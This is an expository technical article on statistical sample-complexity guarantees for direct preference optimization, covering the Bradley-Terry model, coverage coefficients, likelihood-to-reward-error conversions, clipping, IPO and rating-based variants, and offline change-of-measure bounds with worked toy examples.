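# Sample-complexity guarantees for DPO-style alignment and the statistical error term behind them

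## What a sample-complexity guarantee for DPO says

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgments of which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate model that scores responses and then train the language model to score well. DPO replaces both stages with one supervised fit to the comparisons.

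A sample-complexity guarantee is a theorem that gives a number of preference pairs sufficient to bring the trained model within a chosen distance ε of some good comparison model, with a chosen probability. Collecting labels takes time and money, and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the volume of human feedback as a major barrier to getting new capabilities out of preference training. Reading one of these theorems requires a few definitions, a short derivation, and some idea of which symbols can be given a numerical value.

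### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Theorists treat a language model as a policy π that, given a prompt x, assigns probability π(a|x) to each response a. A response is the whole text, not a single token. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model already fine-tuned on example answers.

In the standard setting, the reference policy π_ref also generates the data. A prompt x is drawn from a fixed distribution, π_ref produces two independent responses to it, and an annotator (a person or another model) picks the better one, a⁺, over the other, a⁻. The training set consists of n triples (x, a⁺, a⁻).

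The theorems need an assumption about how annotators choose, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r⋆(x,a), and the annotator prefers a to b with probability

P(a beats b | x) = exp(r⋆(x,a)) / [exp(r⋆(x,a)) + exp(r⋆(x,b))] = σ(r⋆(x,a) − r⋆(x,b)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. A reward gap is therefore the log-odds of winning. A gap of 0 makes the choice a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. Only gaps matter: adding the same number to every reward for a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The theorems also cap the reward, usually between 0 and a maximum R_max. Real preferences can break the model, for instance by running in a circle.

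### From the KL-penalized objective to the DPO loss

The training objective trades reward against distance from the reference policy:

J_β(π) = E[r⋆(x,a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and over responses from π. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π moves away from π_ref. The trainer sets the weight β.

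The DPO loss follows from this objective in four steps.

1. Fix a prompt and collect terms. The objective for that prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆), where

   π⋆(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r⋆(x,a)/β) / Z(x)

   and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(a|x) · exp(r⋆(x,a)/β) over all responses. The first term does not involve π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π⋆. The optimal policy is the reference policy with each probability scaled up or down according to reward.

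2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

   r⋆(x,a) = β log(π⋆(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute the last term, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, but the term depends only on the prompt.

3. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The β log Z(x) terms cancel, and the reward gap becomes a difference of two log ratios, which a language model can evaluate directly.

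4. Put a candidate policy π in the place of π⋆, insert the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, and look for the policy that makes the annotators' actual choices most likely. That means minimizing

   L(π) = −(1/n) Σ log σ( β log(π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)) − β log(π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x)) ).

The implicit reward of a response a to a prompt x under π is β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)). The loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses.

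To see the cancellation in an example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a common one with reference probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a rare one with reference probability 0.1 and reward 1. With β = 0.5, the formula in step 1 gives an optimal policy with probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The implicit rewards are then about −0.247 for the common response and 0.753 for the rare one. Both are lower than the true rewards by the same amount, so their difference is still exactly 1.

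Even this perfect policy has a positive loss, because annotators pick the worse response 27% of the time. Its average loss on pairs containing both responses is 0.58, which is the minimum. At the start of training, when π = π_ref and every implicit reward is zero, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The theory tracks the excess over the minimum.

### The bound and its symbols

Let π̂ be the policy that minimizes the DPO loss and π† a comparison policy, often the optimal one. The difference J(π†) − J(π̂) in the objective is the suboptimality of π̂. A typical guarantee has this form: with probability at least 1 − δ,

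J(π†) − J(π̂) ≤ c · √( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Under such a guarantee, the trained policy falls short of the comparison policy by at most a constant times the square root of a ratio. The numerator grows with how badly the data cover the relevant policies and how many policies training had to choose among, and the denominator is the number of preference pairs. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a bound of this form for a variant of DPO. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, state one for DPO itself.

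Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for n gives the sample complexity, n = c² · C · log(|Π|/δ) / ε². Halving ε, the tolerated shortfall, therefore quadruples the data required.

The symbols differ a lot in how knowable they are.

- n is the number of preference pairs. The trainer knows the count, but the theorem is about independent pairs: a fresh prompt each time and two fresh responses from the reference policy. Fifty pairs built from one prompt are worth less than fifty.
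- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The reader picks it, and caution is cheap, since going from 5% to 0.05% adds only about 4.6 to the logarithm.
- |Π| is the number of policies in the class Π, meaning all the models that training could return. For a fixed network this is one policy per setting of the weights. With 16-bit weights, log|Π| can reach about 11 per parameter, or roughly 89 billion for an eight-billion-parameter model, which makes the bound useless at any realistic n. Theorists therefore substitute a measure of effective complexity. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use an index based on how well the class can fit random labels, and for transformers that index can depend on the size of the weights with no explicit factor for their number. Evaluating it for a production model is another matter.
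- C is a coverage coefficient. The trainer could estimate it for a policy already in hand. The values that appear in the theorems are harder to get at.
- c absorbs everything else, including the reward range R_max, on which it depends exponentially in DPO's case. R_max is a fact about the annotators. Measuring it would take many comparisons between the very best and very worst responses: at R_max = 5 the worst response wins about one in 150 of them.

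The constant c strongly affects the number of pairs required. With C = 10, log(|Π|/δ) = 20, ε = 0.1 and c = 1, the formula gives 20,000 pairs. Viano and colleagues' bound has R_max · exp(2R_max) in place of c, up to a further constant. For R_max = 2 this factor is about 109, which raises the requirement to some 240 million pairs. The absolute numbers are therefore poor guides to a labeling budget, and the formula is more useful for showing how n must grow when ε shrinks or coverage worsens.

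The left-hand side of the guarantee also differs between papers. Huang and colleagues use plain expected reward, while Xie and colleagues and Viano and colleagues keep the KL penalty and bound the gap in J_β. A bound on the gap in J_β implies a bound on the gap in plain reward that is larger by at most β · KL(π† ‖ π_ref). For a policy that always gives the rare response in the toy case, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3, so with β = 0.05 the increase is at most 0.12. Xie and colleagues note that this conversion is possible in general if β is small enough. But a small β also lets the optimal policy move far from the reference, which worsens coverage.

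### Coverage

The coverage coefficient of a policy π is the average, over responses from π, of its probability ratio to the reference policy:

C^π = E over a from π of [ π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ].

Papers usually call it concentrability. In the toy case with reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1:

- the reference policy itself has a coefficient of 1, the smallest possible value;
- a policy that always gives the common response has 1/0.9, about 1.1;
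- a policy that gives each response half the time has 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1, about 2.8;
- a policy that always gives the rare response has 1/0.1, which is 10.

These numbers belong in the bound because the data contain little information about a policy that depends on responses the reference model seldom produces. When the reference policy draws two responses independently, 81% of the pairs contain the common response twice and 1% contain the rare one twice, so only the remaining 18% carry information about which response is better. If the rare response had a reference probability of 0.001 instead, about two pairs in a thousand would be informative, and the coefficient of the always-rare policy would be 1,000.

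The coefficient C under the square root depends on the type of coverage. Single-policy coverage uses the coefficient of the comparison policy π† alone, while all-policy coverage uses the largest coefficient of any policy in the class. If π† is the half-and-half policy and the class also includes the always-rare one, C is 2.8 with single-policy coverage and 10 with all-policy coverage, and the required n grows in proportion. According to Huang and colleagues, DPO's sample complexity scales with all-policy coverage even when the reference model covers π† well. This is because training might return any policy in the class, including one that looks good only because the data contain few of the responses it favors.

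C^π can be estimated for a given model by sampling responses from it and averaging the ratios of their probabilities under π and π_ref. But the ratio for a response is the product of its per-token ratios, so it can be very large. If each token of a 200-token response is 5% more likely under π than under π_ref, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000, and a few such responses can dominate the average. C^π can't be estimated this way for the optimal policy, because nobody has that policy to sample from. The maximum of C^π over a class of neural networks is even harder to obtain.

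### Three sources of error

The bound above has a single error source, finite data. A real run has at least two more.

Statistical error arises because the policy that best fits n noisy comparisons differs from the one that would best fit unlimited data. It is the part of the error that shrinks as n grows.

Approximation error arises when the policy class Π lacks the right policy. The realizability assumption rules this out by requiring Π to contain π⋆, the optimal policy for the regularized objective. Viano and colleagues call this assumption standard and point out that even deriving the DPO loss requires it. In step 1, however, π⋆ is the best of all conceivable policies. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, stress that a network with a fixed number of weights cannot represent every conceivable policy, and they construct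 a small example where this limitation harms DPO.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy class has one adjustable number, θ, which raises the first response's weight while lowering the second's. No value of θ reproduces the true reward gaps. Suppose nearly all the data compare the first response with the third. The first is better, so the fit pushes θ up, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. With β = 10, expected reward drops from 2.00 to about 1.97. Unlimited Bradley-Terry data in the same proportions would not fix this, but a balanced dataset would change the result. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, θ moves in the right direction. The example shows that the theorems need the realizability assumption, though I would not read it as a forecast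 for large models.

Optimization error is the gap that remains when training does not reach the minimum of the loss. The theorems usually define π̂ as the exact minimizer over the class. Actual runs stop much earlier. For example, *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves its main theorem for the exact minimizer but trains its language models for one epoch.

Their paper is one of the few to write the terms out separately. It gives a bound for a more cautious variant of DPO, and the bound is a multiple of the sum of three terms. The first is the smallest squared error in reward differences that any policy in the class can achieve, which is zero under realizability. The second is the statistical term, which is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of unlabeled response pairs in the final fit. The third is specific to their method. A corollary covers approximate minimizers by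 adding a term proportional to the remaining gap in the loss.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate the excess loss itself in a similar way, again with an added optimization term. Xia and colleagues also analyze a relative of DPO that directly maximizes how often people prefer the policy's responses to the reference policy's. Their bound for a finite number of training steps adds a separate term for the gap that remains after training. These results take the gap as an input and don't establish how small it is after a given amount of training.

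Most theorems assume that π⋆ is in the class and that training finds the exact minimizer. Both extra terms are then zero, leaving only the statistical error.

### Two conversions

The proofs then have to get from a low value of the DPO loss to a high value of the objective. They do it in two conversions, with the error in reward differences as the middle quantity. Define

ε_stat² = E[ (implicit reward difference under π̂ − true reward difference)² ],

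with the average taken over the distribution that produced the training pairs.

The first conversion turns loss into squared error. If the excess DPO loss of π̂ is small, its predicted preference probabilities are close to the true ones. If rewards are also bounded, the reward differences behind those probabilities must be close too.

The second conversion is from squared error to suboptimality. The squared error is small on average over pairs from the reference policy, but suboptimality depends on the responses that π̂ and π† produce. Coverage, measured by C, limits how much the error can grow under this change of distribution, which gives a suboptimality bound of order √(C · ε_stat²).

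In the toy case, suppose training yields an implicit reward difference of 0.8 where the true one is 1. The error of 0.2 affects only the 18% of training pairs that contain both responses, so ε_stat² is 0.0072 and ε_stat is 0.085. When one response comes from the always-rare policy and the other from the reference policy, the two differ 90% of the time, and the average error rises to 0.18, about twice ε_stat. With a coverage coefficient of 10, the conversion permits a factor of up to √10, or 3.2.

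## From preference loss to squared error in reward differences

Minimizing the DPO loss is maximum-likelihood estimation over a class of preference models, with one model for each policy. The first conversion starts from a standard bound for maximum-likelihood estimators.

For a given pair, Δ⋆ is the true reward difference and Δ̂ is the implicit reward difference under the trained policy π̂. The corresponding win probabilities for the first response are p⋆ = σ(Δ⋆) and p̂ = σ(Δ̂). E is the average over fresh pairs from the distribution that produced the training data.

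### From likelihood to preference probabilities

The squared Hellinger distance measures how far apart two predictions for the same pair are:

H² = (√p̂ − √p⋆)² + (√(1−p̂) − √(1−p⋆))².

It is zero when the predictions agree and never exceeds 2. The proof in Huang and colleagues begins with a textbook lemma: with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[H²] ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The argument takes four steps.

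1. Fix one policy π and let H compare it with the truth. For a random labeled pair, divide the probability that π gives to the annotator's choice by the true probability of that choice. The square root of this ratio has mean 1 − E[H²]/2, which is at most exp(−E[H²]/2).
2. The pairs are independent, so the means multiply. The square root of the likelihood ratio for the whole dataset has mean at most exp(−n·E[H²]/2).
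3. A non-negative quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of |Π|/δ with probability at most δ/|Π|. Adding up these failure probabilities over the class shows that, with probability 1 − δ, every policy's square-root ratio is at most (|Π|/δ) · exp(−n·E[H²]/2).
4. Realizability puts π⋆ in the class, and π⋆ predicts exactly the true preference probabilities. Since π̂ has the highest likelihood in the class, its ratio to the truth is at least 1. Then 1 ≤ (|Π|/δ) · exp(−n·E[H²]/2), and taking logarithms gives the lemma.

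The algebra in Step 4 also applies when training stops short of the minimum. If the training loss of π̂ is higher than that of π⋆ by g, it gives E[H²] ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n + g, so at this stage the optimization error adds to the statistical term.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (p̂ − p⋆)² ≤ H², so the mean squared error in the predicted probabilities has the same bound. With log(|Π|/δ) = 20 and n = 20,000, the bound is 0.002, so the typical error in a predicted preference probability is at most about 4.5 percentage points, whatever the reward range.

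### Inverting the sigmoid

Rewards are log-odds, so the proof has to turn an error in probability into an error in log-odds. The slope of the sigmoid at x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and its inverse is

1/σ′(x) = e^x + 2 + e^(−x).

This is how much the reward difference changes per unit change in probability. It is 4 at x = 0 and grows exponentially as x moves away from 0.

| Reward gap x | Worse response wins about | Inverse slope | Inverse slope squared |
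|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time in 4 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 1 time in 8 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 1 time in 150 | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 1 time in 22,000 | 22,000 | 485 million |

Suppose for now that Δ̂ and Δ⋆ both lie between −R_max and R_max. By the mean value theorem, |Δ̂ − Δ⋆| is at most |p̂ − p⋆| times the inverse slope at R_max. Squaring and averaging gives

ε_stat² ≤ (e^(R_max) + 2 + e^(−R_max))² · 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

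This is where the exponential factor in the reward range comes from. With the earlier value of 0.002, R_max = 2 gives a bound on ε_stat of 0.43. With R_max = 5, the bound is 6.7, which is useless because even an untrained policy, whose implicit reward differences are zero, has an error of at most 5.

The square in this factor comes partly from the method of proof. Probabilities near 0 or 1 are easier to estimate than those near one half. The Hellinger distance H accounts for this, but converting it to plain probability differences loses the advantage. Bounding the error in reward differences directly in terms of H avoids this loss. As t varies, the point (√σ(t), √(1−σ(t))) moves along the unit circle at speed ½√σ′(t), and H is the straight-line distance between two such points. So (Δ̂ − Δ⋆)² is at most about 5H² times the inverse slope, which is no longer squared. For R_max = 5, this lowers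 the bound on ε_stat from 6.7 to 1.2. Viano and colleagues obtain a similarly mild factor, R_max²·e^(R_max), in their theorem for a method that combines preferences with ratings.

One factor of the inverse slope is unavoidable, however. A single comparison at gap x carries Fisher information σ′(x) about the gap, so no unbiased estimate from n comparisons can have a variance below the inverse slope divided by n. Estimating a gap of 5 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 15,000 comparisons, and a gap of 10 takes 2.2 million. At large gaps, nearly all the information comes from the rare comparisons in which the lower-reward response is preferred. Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Viano and colleagues mention a conjecture that no method can avoid it with a fixed set of rankings, although methods that generate new responses during training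 can move it into lower-order terms.

All these bounds apply the worst-case slope to every pair. If most training pairs have gaps near 1, and the policy's predictions for them are similarly moderate, the relevant factor for those pairs is about 5. R_max matters for the few pairs at the extremes.

### V_max and clipping

The derivation assumed that implicit reward differences stay within the true reward range, but the DPO loss does not enforce this. A policy that predicts a preference with 99.99% probability has an implicit reward difference of 9.2, and one that predicts it with 99.9999% probability has a difference of 13.8. The likelihood hardly distinguishes the two, so a bound on the reward error needs a separate limit on how large the policies' implicit reward differences can be.

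That limit is V_max, the largest absolute implicit reward difference that any policy in the class assigns to any pair of responses. Huang and colleagues assume V_max ≥ R_max ≥ 1 and prove that

|Δ̂ − Δ⋆| ≤ 4 · V_max · e^(2R_max) · H.

V_max enters linearly, with only R_max in the exponent. The reason is that once Δ̂ runs far past Δ⋆, the gap in probability stops shrinking. If Δ⋆ = 5 and Δ̂ grows without limit, p̂ − p⋆ settles at 0.0067, and from then on the ratio of reward error to probability error grows only in proportion to Δ̂. Squaring the inequality and inserting the likelihood bound gives

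ε_stat² ≤ 32 · V_max² · e^(4R_max) · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

This is the V_max²·e^(4R_max) form that recurs in the literature. It covers ordinary DPO, since the argument uses only the likelihood and the two ranges. But the constants are very loose. For R_max = V_max = 2 and the same data as before, it gives 382, whereas the mean value argument gave 0.18. The exponent of 4 comes mostly from a convenient inequality in the lemma, which uses e^(2R_max) where e^(R_max) would suffice.

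Huang and colleagues reach the same order by a longer path, because their method, χPO, clips. χPO replaces the log ratio in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, and it cuts off each implicit reward difference at ±2R_max before applying the sigmoid. The true differences lie within ±R_max, so clipping never alters the correct model. Their ε_stat² is the squared error of the clipped differences, and they bound it by

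128 · R_max² · e^(4R_max) · log(|Π|/δ) / n,

with no V_max at all. (A reader who checks the constant should set the true range to R_max and the implicit range to 2R_max in the lemma. The proof as printed sets both to 2R_max, which would give e^(8R_max).)

The bound depends on V_max again once the proof returns to unclipped differences, which is necessary because π̂ is optimal for its own unclipped implicit reward. Clipping changes a difference only if |Δ̂| exceeds 2R_max. The clipped value is then off by at least R_max, so this happens on at most a fraction ε_stat²/R_max² of pairs. Removing the clipping adds at most V_max to the error on each of these pairs. The unclipped squared error is therefore at most 4(V_max/R_max)² times the clipped one, or 512 · V_max² · e^(4R_max) · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

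In training, clipping removes the gradient on a pair once its implicit reward difference passes 2R_max, so the loss on that pair stops pushing the difference further. Clipping has to act on differences because implicit rewards match true ones only up to an unknown constant for each prompt, so capping each response's implicit reward separately could exclude the optimal policy from the class. Huang and colleagues say that V_max can be measured and controlled in practice. This is easy on the training pairs, but the assumption covers every pair of responses under every policy in the class, and they acknowledge that enforcing it could require checking all of them. In their summarization experiments, they instead clipped the scaled log ratio of each response to between −88 and 20, largely for numerical stability.

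### What "statistical error term in the loss" can mean

Papers and discussions use this phrase, or something close to it, for three quantities.

- **The excess preference loss** is the expected DPO loss of π̂ minus the smallest possible expected loss. It equals the average KL divergence from the true choice probabilities to the predicted ones. A held-out set gives an estimate of the loss itself, but the minimum depends on how noisy the annotators are, which is usually unknown.
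- **The squared error ε_stat²** is the error in reward differences that a small excess loss implies. It exists only in the analysis, because computing it would require the true rewards.
- **A squared-error term in an idealized loss** is a device for explaining or proving something. The theorist writes down a loss containing (Δ − Δ⋆)², as though Δ⋆ were known, and then shows that a practical method does nearly as well.

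The increase in preference loss and the squared error in the reward difference can differ greatly in size. In the two-response example with a true difference of 1, an implicit difference of 0.8 raises the average loss on informative pairs by 0.004, and the squared error is 0.04. If the true difference is 5 and the implicit one is 6, the loss rises by only 0.0025, while the squared error is 1. A loss curve would show the second policy as the better fit, although its absolute error in the reward difference is five times as large.

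In practice, the DPO loss is usually a single log-sigmoid of the implicit reward difference, with no added squared-error term. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a comparison of training methods, uses this version and remarks that DPO lacks a theoretical guarantee on how a decrease in the loss increases expected reward. This is true of a training curve, where a fall in the loss from 0.65 to 0.60 implies nothing by itself about reward. The theorems concern the end of the curve, where an excess loss close to zero forces the squared error to be small. They need coverage to turn that small error into a guarantee about expected reward.

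### Other losses

The squared error that a given excess loss permits depends on the curvature of the loss. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) center their analysis on this dependence in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, which covers DPO and many related methods. They assume a constant c such that the excess loss is at least c/2 times the mean squared error in differences, so an excess loss of ε implies a squared error of at most 2ε/c. For the logistic loss, c shrinks exponentially as the range of the differences grows, which is the inverse-slope problem again. For a squared loss, c does not depend on that range.

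They take the excess loss as an input and note that it typically scales as √(d/n), where d is the complexity of the policy class. This rate is slower than the one from the likelihood argument. If the excess loss falls as 1/√n, so does the squared error, and cutting the squared error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as much data, compared with ten times as much under the likelihood bound. A comparison of two guarantees should therefore account for which of these arguments each one uses for the first conversion.

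The best-known squared loss for preference data is that of IPO (identity preference optimization). If h is the difference of log ratios between the preferred and the dispreferred response, so that the implicit reward difference is βh, IPO minimizes the average of

(h − 1/(2β))².

IPO's loss has constant curvature, but when averaged over the annotator's two possible choices, it is minimized by an implicit reward difference of p⋆ − ½ instead of the log-odds of p⋆. This difference is 0.23 for a true reward gap of 1 and 0.49995 for a gap of 10. Recovering Bradley-Terry rewards from it still requires inverting the sigmoid, which reintroduces the exponential factor.

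IPO's target also conflicts with Bradley-Terry data. If three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, IPO's targets for the two neighboring pairs are 0.23 each, so any policy that meets both has a difference of 0.46 between the best response and the worst. The target for that pair is 0.38, so no policy can meet all three. Agarwal and colleagues say that realizability is the main assumption that might fail for the squared loss, and that its preference model, in which win probability is linear in the reward gap, is less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

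Regression on known rewards avoids both problems. Suppose each training pair comes with a rating gap, a numerical estimate of how much better one response is. Distilled DPO fits the implicit reward difference to this gap by least squares, and the iterative method REBEL also regresses on reward differences. If the ratings equal the true gaps plus independent noise with mean zero, the excess expected loss is exactly ε_stat², so there is no sigmoid to invert. Viano and colleagues derive a bound for Distilled DPO in which R_max² plus the noise variance replaces DPO's R_max²·e^(4R_max). With R_max = 5 and a noise variance of 1, the new expression equals 26, compared with about 12 billion for DPO.

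Viano and colleagues also propose ML-RDPO, which adds a squared-error term for ratings to the DPO loss and weights it by how reliable the ratings are. This squared error is part of the training loss itself, but it measures the distance to collected ratings and is absent for pairs without them.

The exponential improvement in the bound did not bring a matching advantage in the experiments. These used three models of seven or eight billion parameters, fine-tuned with ratings from a GPT-4 evaluator and tested on two chat benchmarks. Distilled DPO, which uses only the ratings, did worse than the best methods that combine ratings with rankings. The theory assumes that ratings and annotators share one reward scale, which a language model's scores may not follow. DPO's bound is also so loose that an improvement on it is weak evidence about the actual gap between the methods.

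### Curvature in a summarization experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested their account of curvature on the TL;DR summarization benchmark. They took a T5 model with 770 million parameters, already fine-tuned on human summaries, and trained it further with either a logistic or a squared loss. They tried each loss with and without dividing by the reference policy's probabilities. With the division, the logistic loss is DPO and the squared loss is IPO. They used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the resulting summaries with those of the starting model.

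Both logistic versions improved quickly, peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared versions improved at a similar rate at first, then held steady. Dividing by the reference probabilities gave a small but consistent benefit with the squared loss. During the logistic runs, the probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses both fell sharply, and the dispreferred ones fell faster. The differences kept growing and the training loss approached zero.

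At the end of training, the average difference in log ratios was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. The estimated curvature was 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for IPO. DPO's best β was 0.1, so its average implicit reward difference was about 7.3, where the slope of the sigmoid matches the estimated curvature. At these curvatures, an excess loss of 0.001 is compatible with a mean squared reward error of 3 under DPO and 0.001 under IPO.

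With an implicit reward difference of 7.3, the lower-reward summary should be preferred in only about one of 1,500 comparisons, which is implausible for judgments of summaries. The policy reached this difference because each training pair has a single label. Widening the difference on a correctly ordered pair always lowers its logistic loss, whereas the squared loss has a finite target and penalizes overshooting. V_max is a practical concern for long DPO runs because a flexible enough model will drift toward whatever limit there is.

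The experiment is consistent with the theory but doesn't isolate the cause. The authors suspect that the falling likelihoods led to the collapse, but they measured curvature at the end of training, after the collapse, so low curvature could be a result of it. They also used an average difference in place of the maximum. DPO did fine for the first 2,000 steps. Their framework treats early stopping as a restriction on the policy class, which fairly describes how a short run affects V_max.

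### Linear classes and a data-dependent constant

For a finite class, the complexity term is log|Π|. If the reward is linear in d known features of the prompt and response, the number of features takes its place. The squared error in reward differences, averaged over the training pairs, is then of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² · n),

where γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the allowed range. The factor 1/γ² is the squared inverse slope from the table above, so the exponential dependence remains. This d/n bound comes from work by Zhu and colleagues in 2023. It carries over to DPO if the log ratio between policy and reference is linear in fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. That does not hold for a language model when training changes all its weights.

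Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the parameter-counting approach to smooth nonlinear reward models. The earlier nonlinear result included a term that stayed positive however much data there was. Theirs goes to zero as n grows, under conditions on the derivatives of the reward, the size of the parameter space and the data. In the linear case, and without an optional regularization term, the bound on the squared error is

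(d + 2√(d·log(2/δ)) + 2·log(2/δ)) / (ζ² · n),

where ζ is again the smallest sigmoid slope.

The condition on the data involves a number α, which is calculated from the gradient of each training pair's reward difference with respect to the d parameters. Averaging the outer products of these gradients with themselves gives a matrix, and α is its smallest eigenvalue. α is positive only if the pairs carry information about every direction in parameter space. A second version of the theorem evaluates the matrix at the learned parameters instead of the unknown true ones, so a researcher can compute it after training.

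The bound is vacuous if α is zero, as Chen and colleagues note. Each pair contributes a matrix of rank one, so α is zero whenever there are fewer pairs than parameters. Huang and colleagues' summarization experiments used about 93,000 training pairs for a model with roughly a billion parameters. The bound is therefore vacuous for full fine-tuning at that scale, and even an adapter with a few million trainable weights would need millions of pairs before α could be positive.

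In their test, Chen and colleagues trained an 84-parameter reward model for a simulated running robot on 100 preference samples, then added 50 more. Accuracy on the full preference dataset rose from 73% to 77% when the added samples were random, and to 96% when they were chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue. The eigenvalue was evidently a good guide to which data to collect, but the error formula is much less informative at this scale. For a linear model with 84 parameters, reward differences within ±2 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 115,000 pairs to bring the squared error down to 0.1.

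## From squared error to suboptimality with a fixed dataset

With a fixed dataset, the trainer cannot collect new labels on responses from the comparison policy π† or the learned policy π̂. The second conversion must therefore bound the reward error on those responses using ε_stat, which measures error only on pairs from the reference policy.

### The change of measure

Let r̂(x,a) = β log(π̂(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) be the implicit reward of the learned policy. The argument takes four steps.

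1. Put r̂ in the objective in place of the true reward. The value of any policy π becomes E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which simplifies to −β · KL(π ‖ π̂). This is never positive and equals zero at π = π̂, so the learned policy is optimal for its own implicit reward.

2. The true objective of a policy is this value plus the policy's average of r⋆ − r̂. Subtracting one policy from the other gives

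   J_β(π†) − J_β(π̂) = E_π†[r⋆ − r̂] − E_π̂[r⋆ − r̂] − β · KL(π† ‖ π̂).

The last term only lowers the right-hand side, so dropping it leaves a valid upper bound. That bound is the reward error under π† minus the reward error under π̂.

3. Center both errors. The implicit reward matches the true one only up to a constant for each prompt, so neither average means much alone. Both policies answer the same prompts, so subtracting the average error on a reference response from each leaves their difference unchanged. Each average now concerns Δ⋆ − Δ̂, the error in the reward difference between a response from π† or π̂ and one from π_ref.

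4. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. When the first response comes from a policy π,

   E|Δ⋆ − Δ̂| = E_ref[ (π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) · |Δ⋆ − Δ̂| ] ≤ √C^π · ε_stat,

   where E_ref means that both responses come from π_ref. The coefficient appears because the mean squared ratio under π_ref equals the mean ratio under π.

Together these steps give

J_β(π†) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (√C^π† + √C^π̂) · ε_stat.

For plain expected reward, the right-hand side gains β · KL(π† ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref).

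Huang and colleagues make essentially this argument. Centering on a reference response can make the bound much smaller. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares a response from π† directly with one from π̂, so both responses change distribution at once. Its bound is proportional to the largest probability ratio rather than its square root. If that ratio is 1,000 and ε_stat is 0.05, this bound is 50, while the centered bound is at most 3.2.

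### Why the learned policy's coverage matters

Suppose ε_stat = 0.05, the comparison policy has a coverage coefficient of 10, and the learned policy has one of 1,000. The comparison policy contributes √10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16 to the bound, and the learned policy contributes √1,000 × 0.05 ≈ 1.58. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards of two policies can differ by at most 1, so the learned policy's term alone makes the bound uninformative. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require about 250 times as many preference pairs.

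The learned policy's term is also more likely to be close to its Cauchy–Schwarz bound, which is tightest when large errors coincide with large ratios. The learned policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), so overrating a response by e multiplies its weight by exp(e/β). This shifts probability toward responses whose implicit reward is too high. The comparison policy doesn't depend on the data, so errors on its responses can partly cancel.

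A guarantee made before training must hold for any policy that training might produce, so for plain DPO the second term becomes all-policy coverage. The DPO loss does not remove this requirement, because two policies that agree on the training pairs have the same loss whatever they do elsewhere. Huang and colleagues call the inequality tight for such methods.

Shrinking the policy class has limited benefit because realizability requires the class to contain π⋆, whose probability ratio to the reference policy can approach exp(R_max/β). For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, exp(R_max/β) is about 22,000.

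### A counterexample with three responses

Song and colleagues argue that the dependence is real. They assume that, up to a fixed normalizing term, the implicit reward is close to the true reward in mean square over responses from π_ref. This is a stronger assumption than preference data can justify. They then construct a policy that satisfies it and still has an objective value of minus infinity.

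Suppose there are three responses, and both π_ref and the optimal policy π⋆ give the third zero probability. Another policy multiplies π⋆'s probabilities for the first two by exp(−s/β) and gives the remaining probability to the third. Its implicit rewards for the first two are both too low by s, so its mean squared error is s², which can be arbitrarily small. With s = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the first two responses keep 61% of their probability and the third gets 39%. The policy's KL divergence from π_ref is infinite because π_ref gives the third response zero probability.

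The implicit rewards of the first two responses are off by the same amount, so their difference is correct and ε_stat is zero. On these data the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities, so moving 99% of the probability to the third response would keep the loss at its minimum as long as that ratio stayed the same. More data would not help, because the third response never appears.

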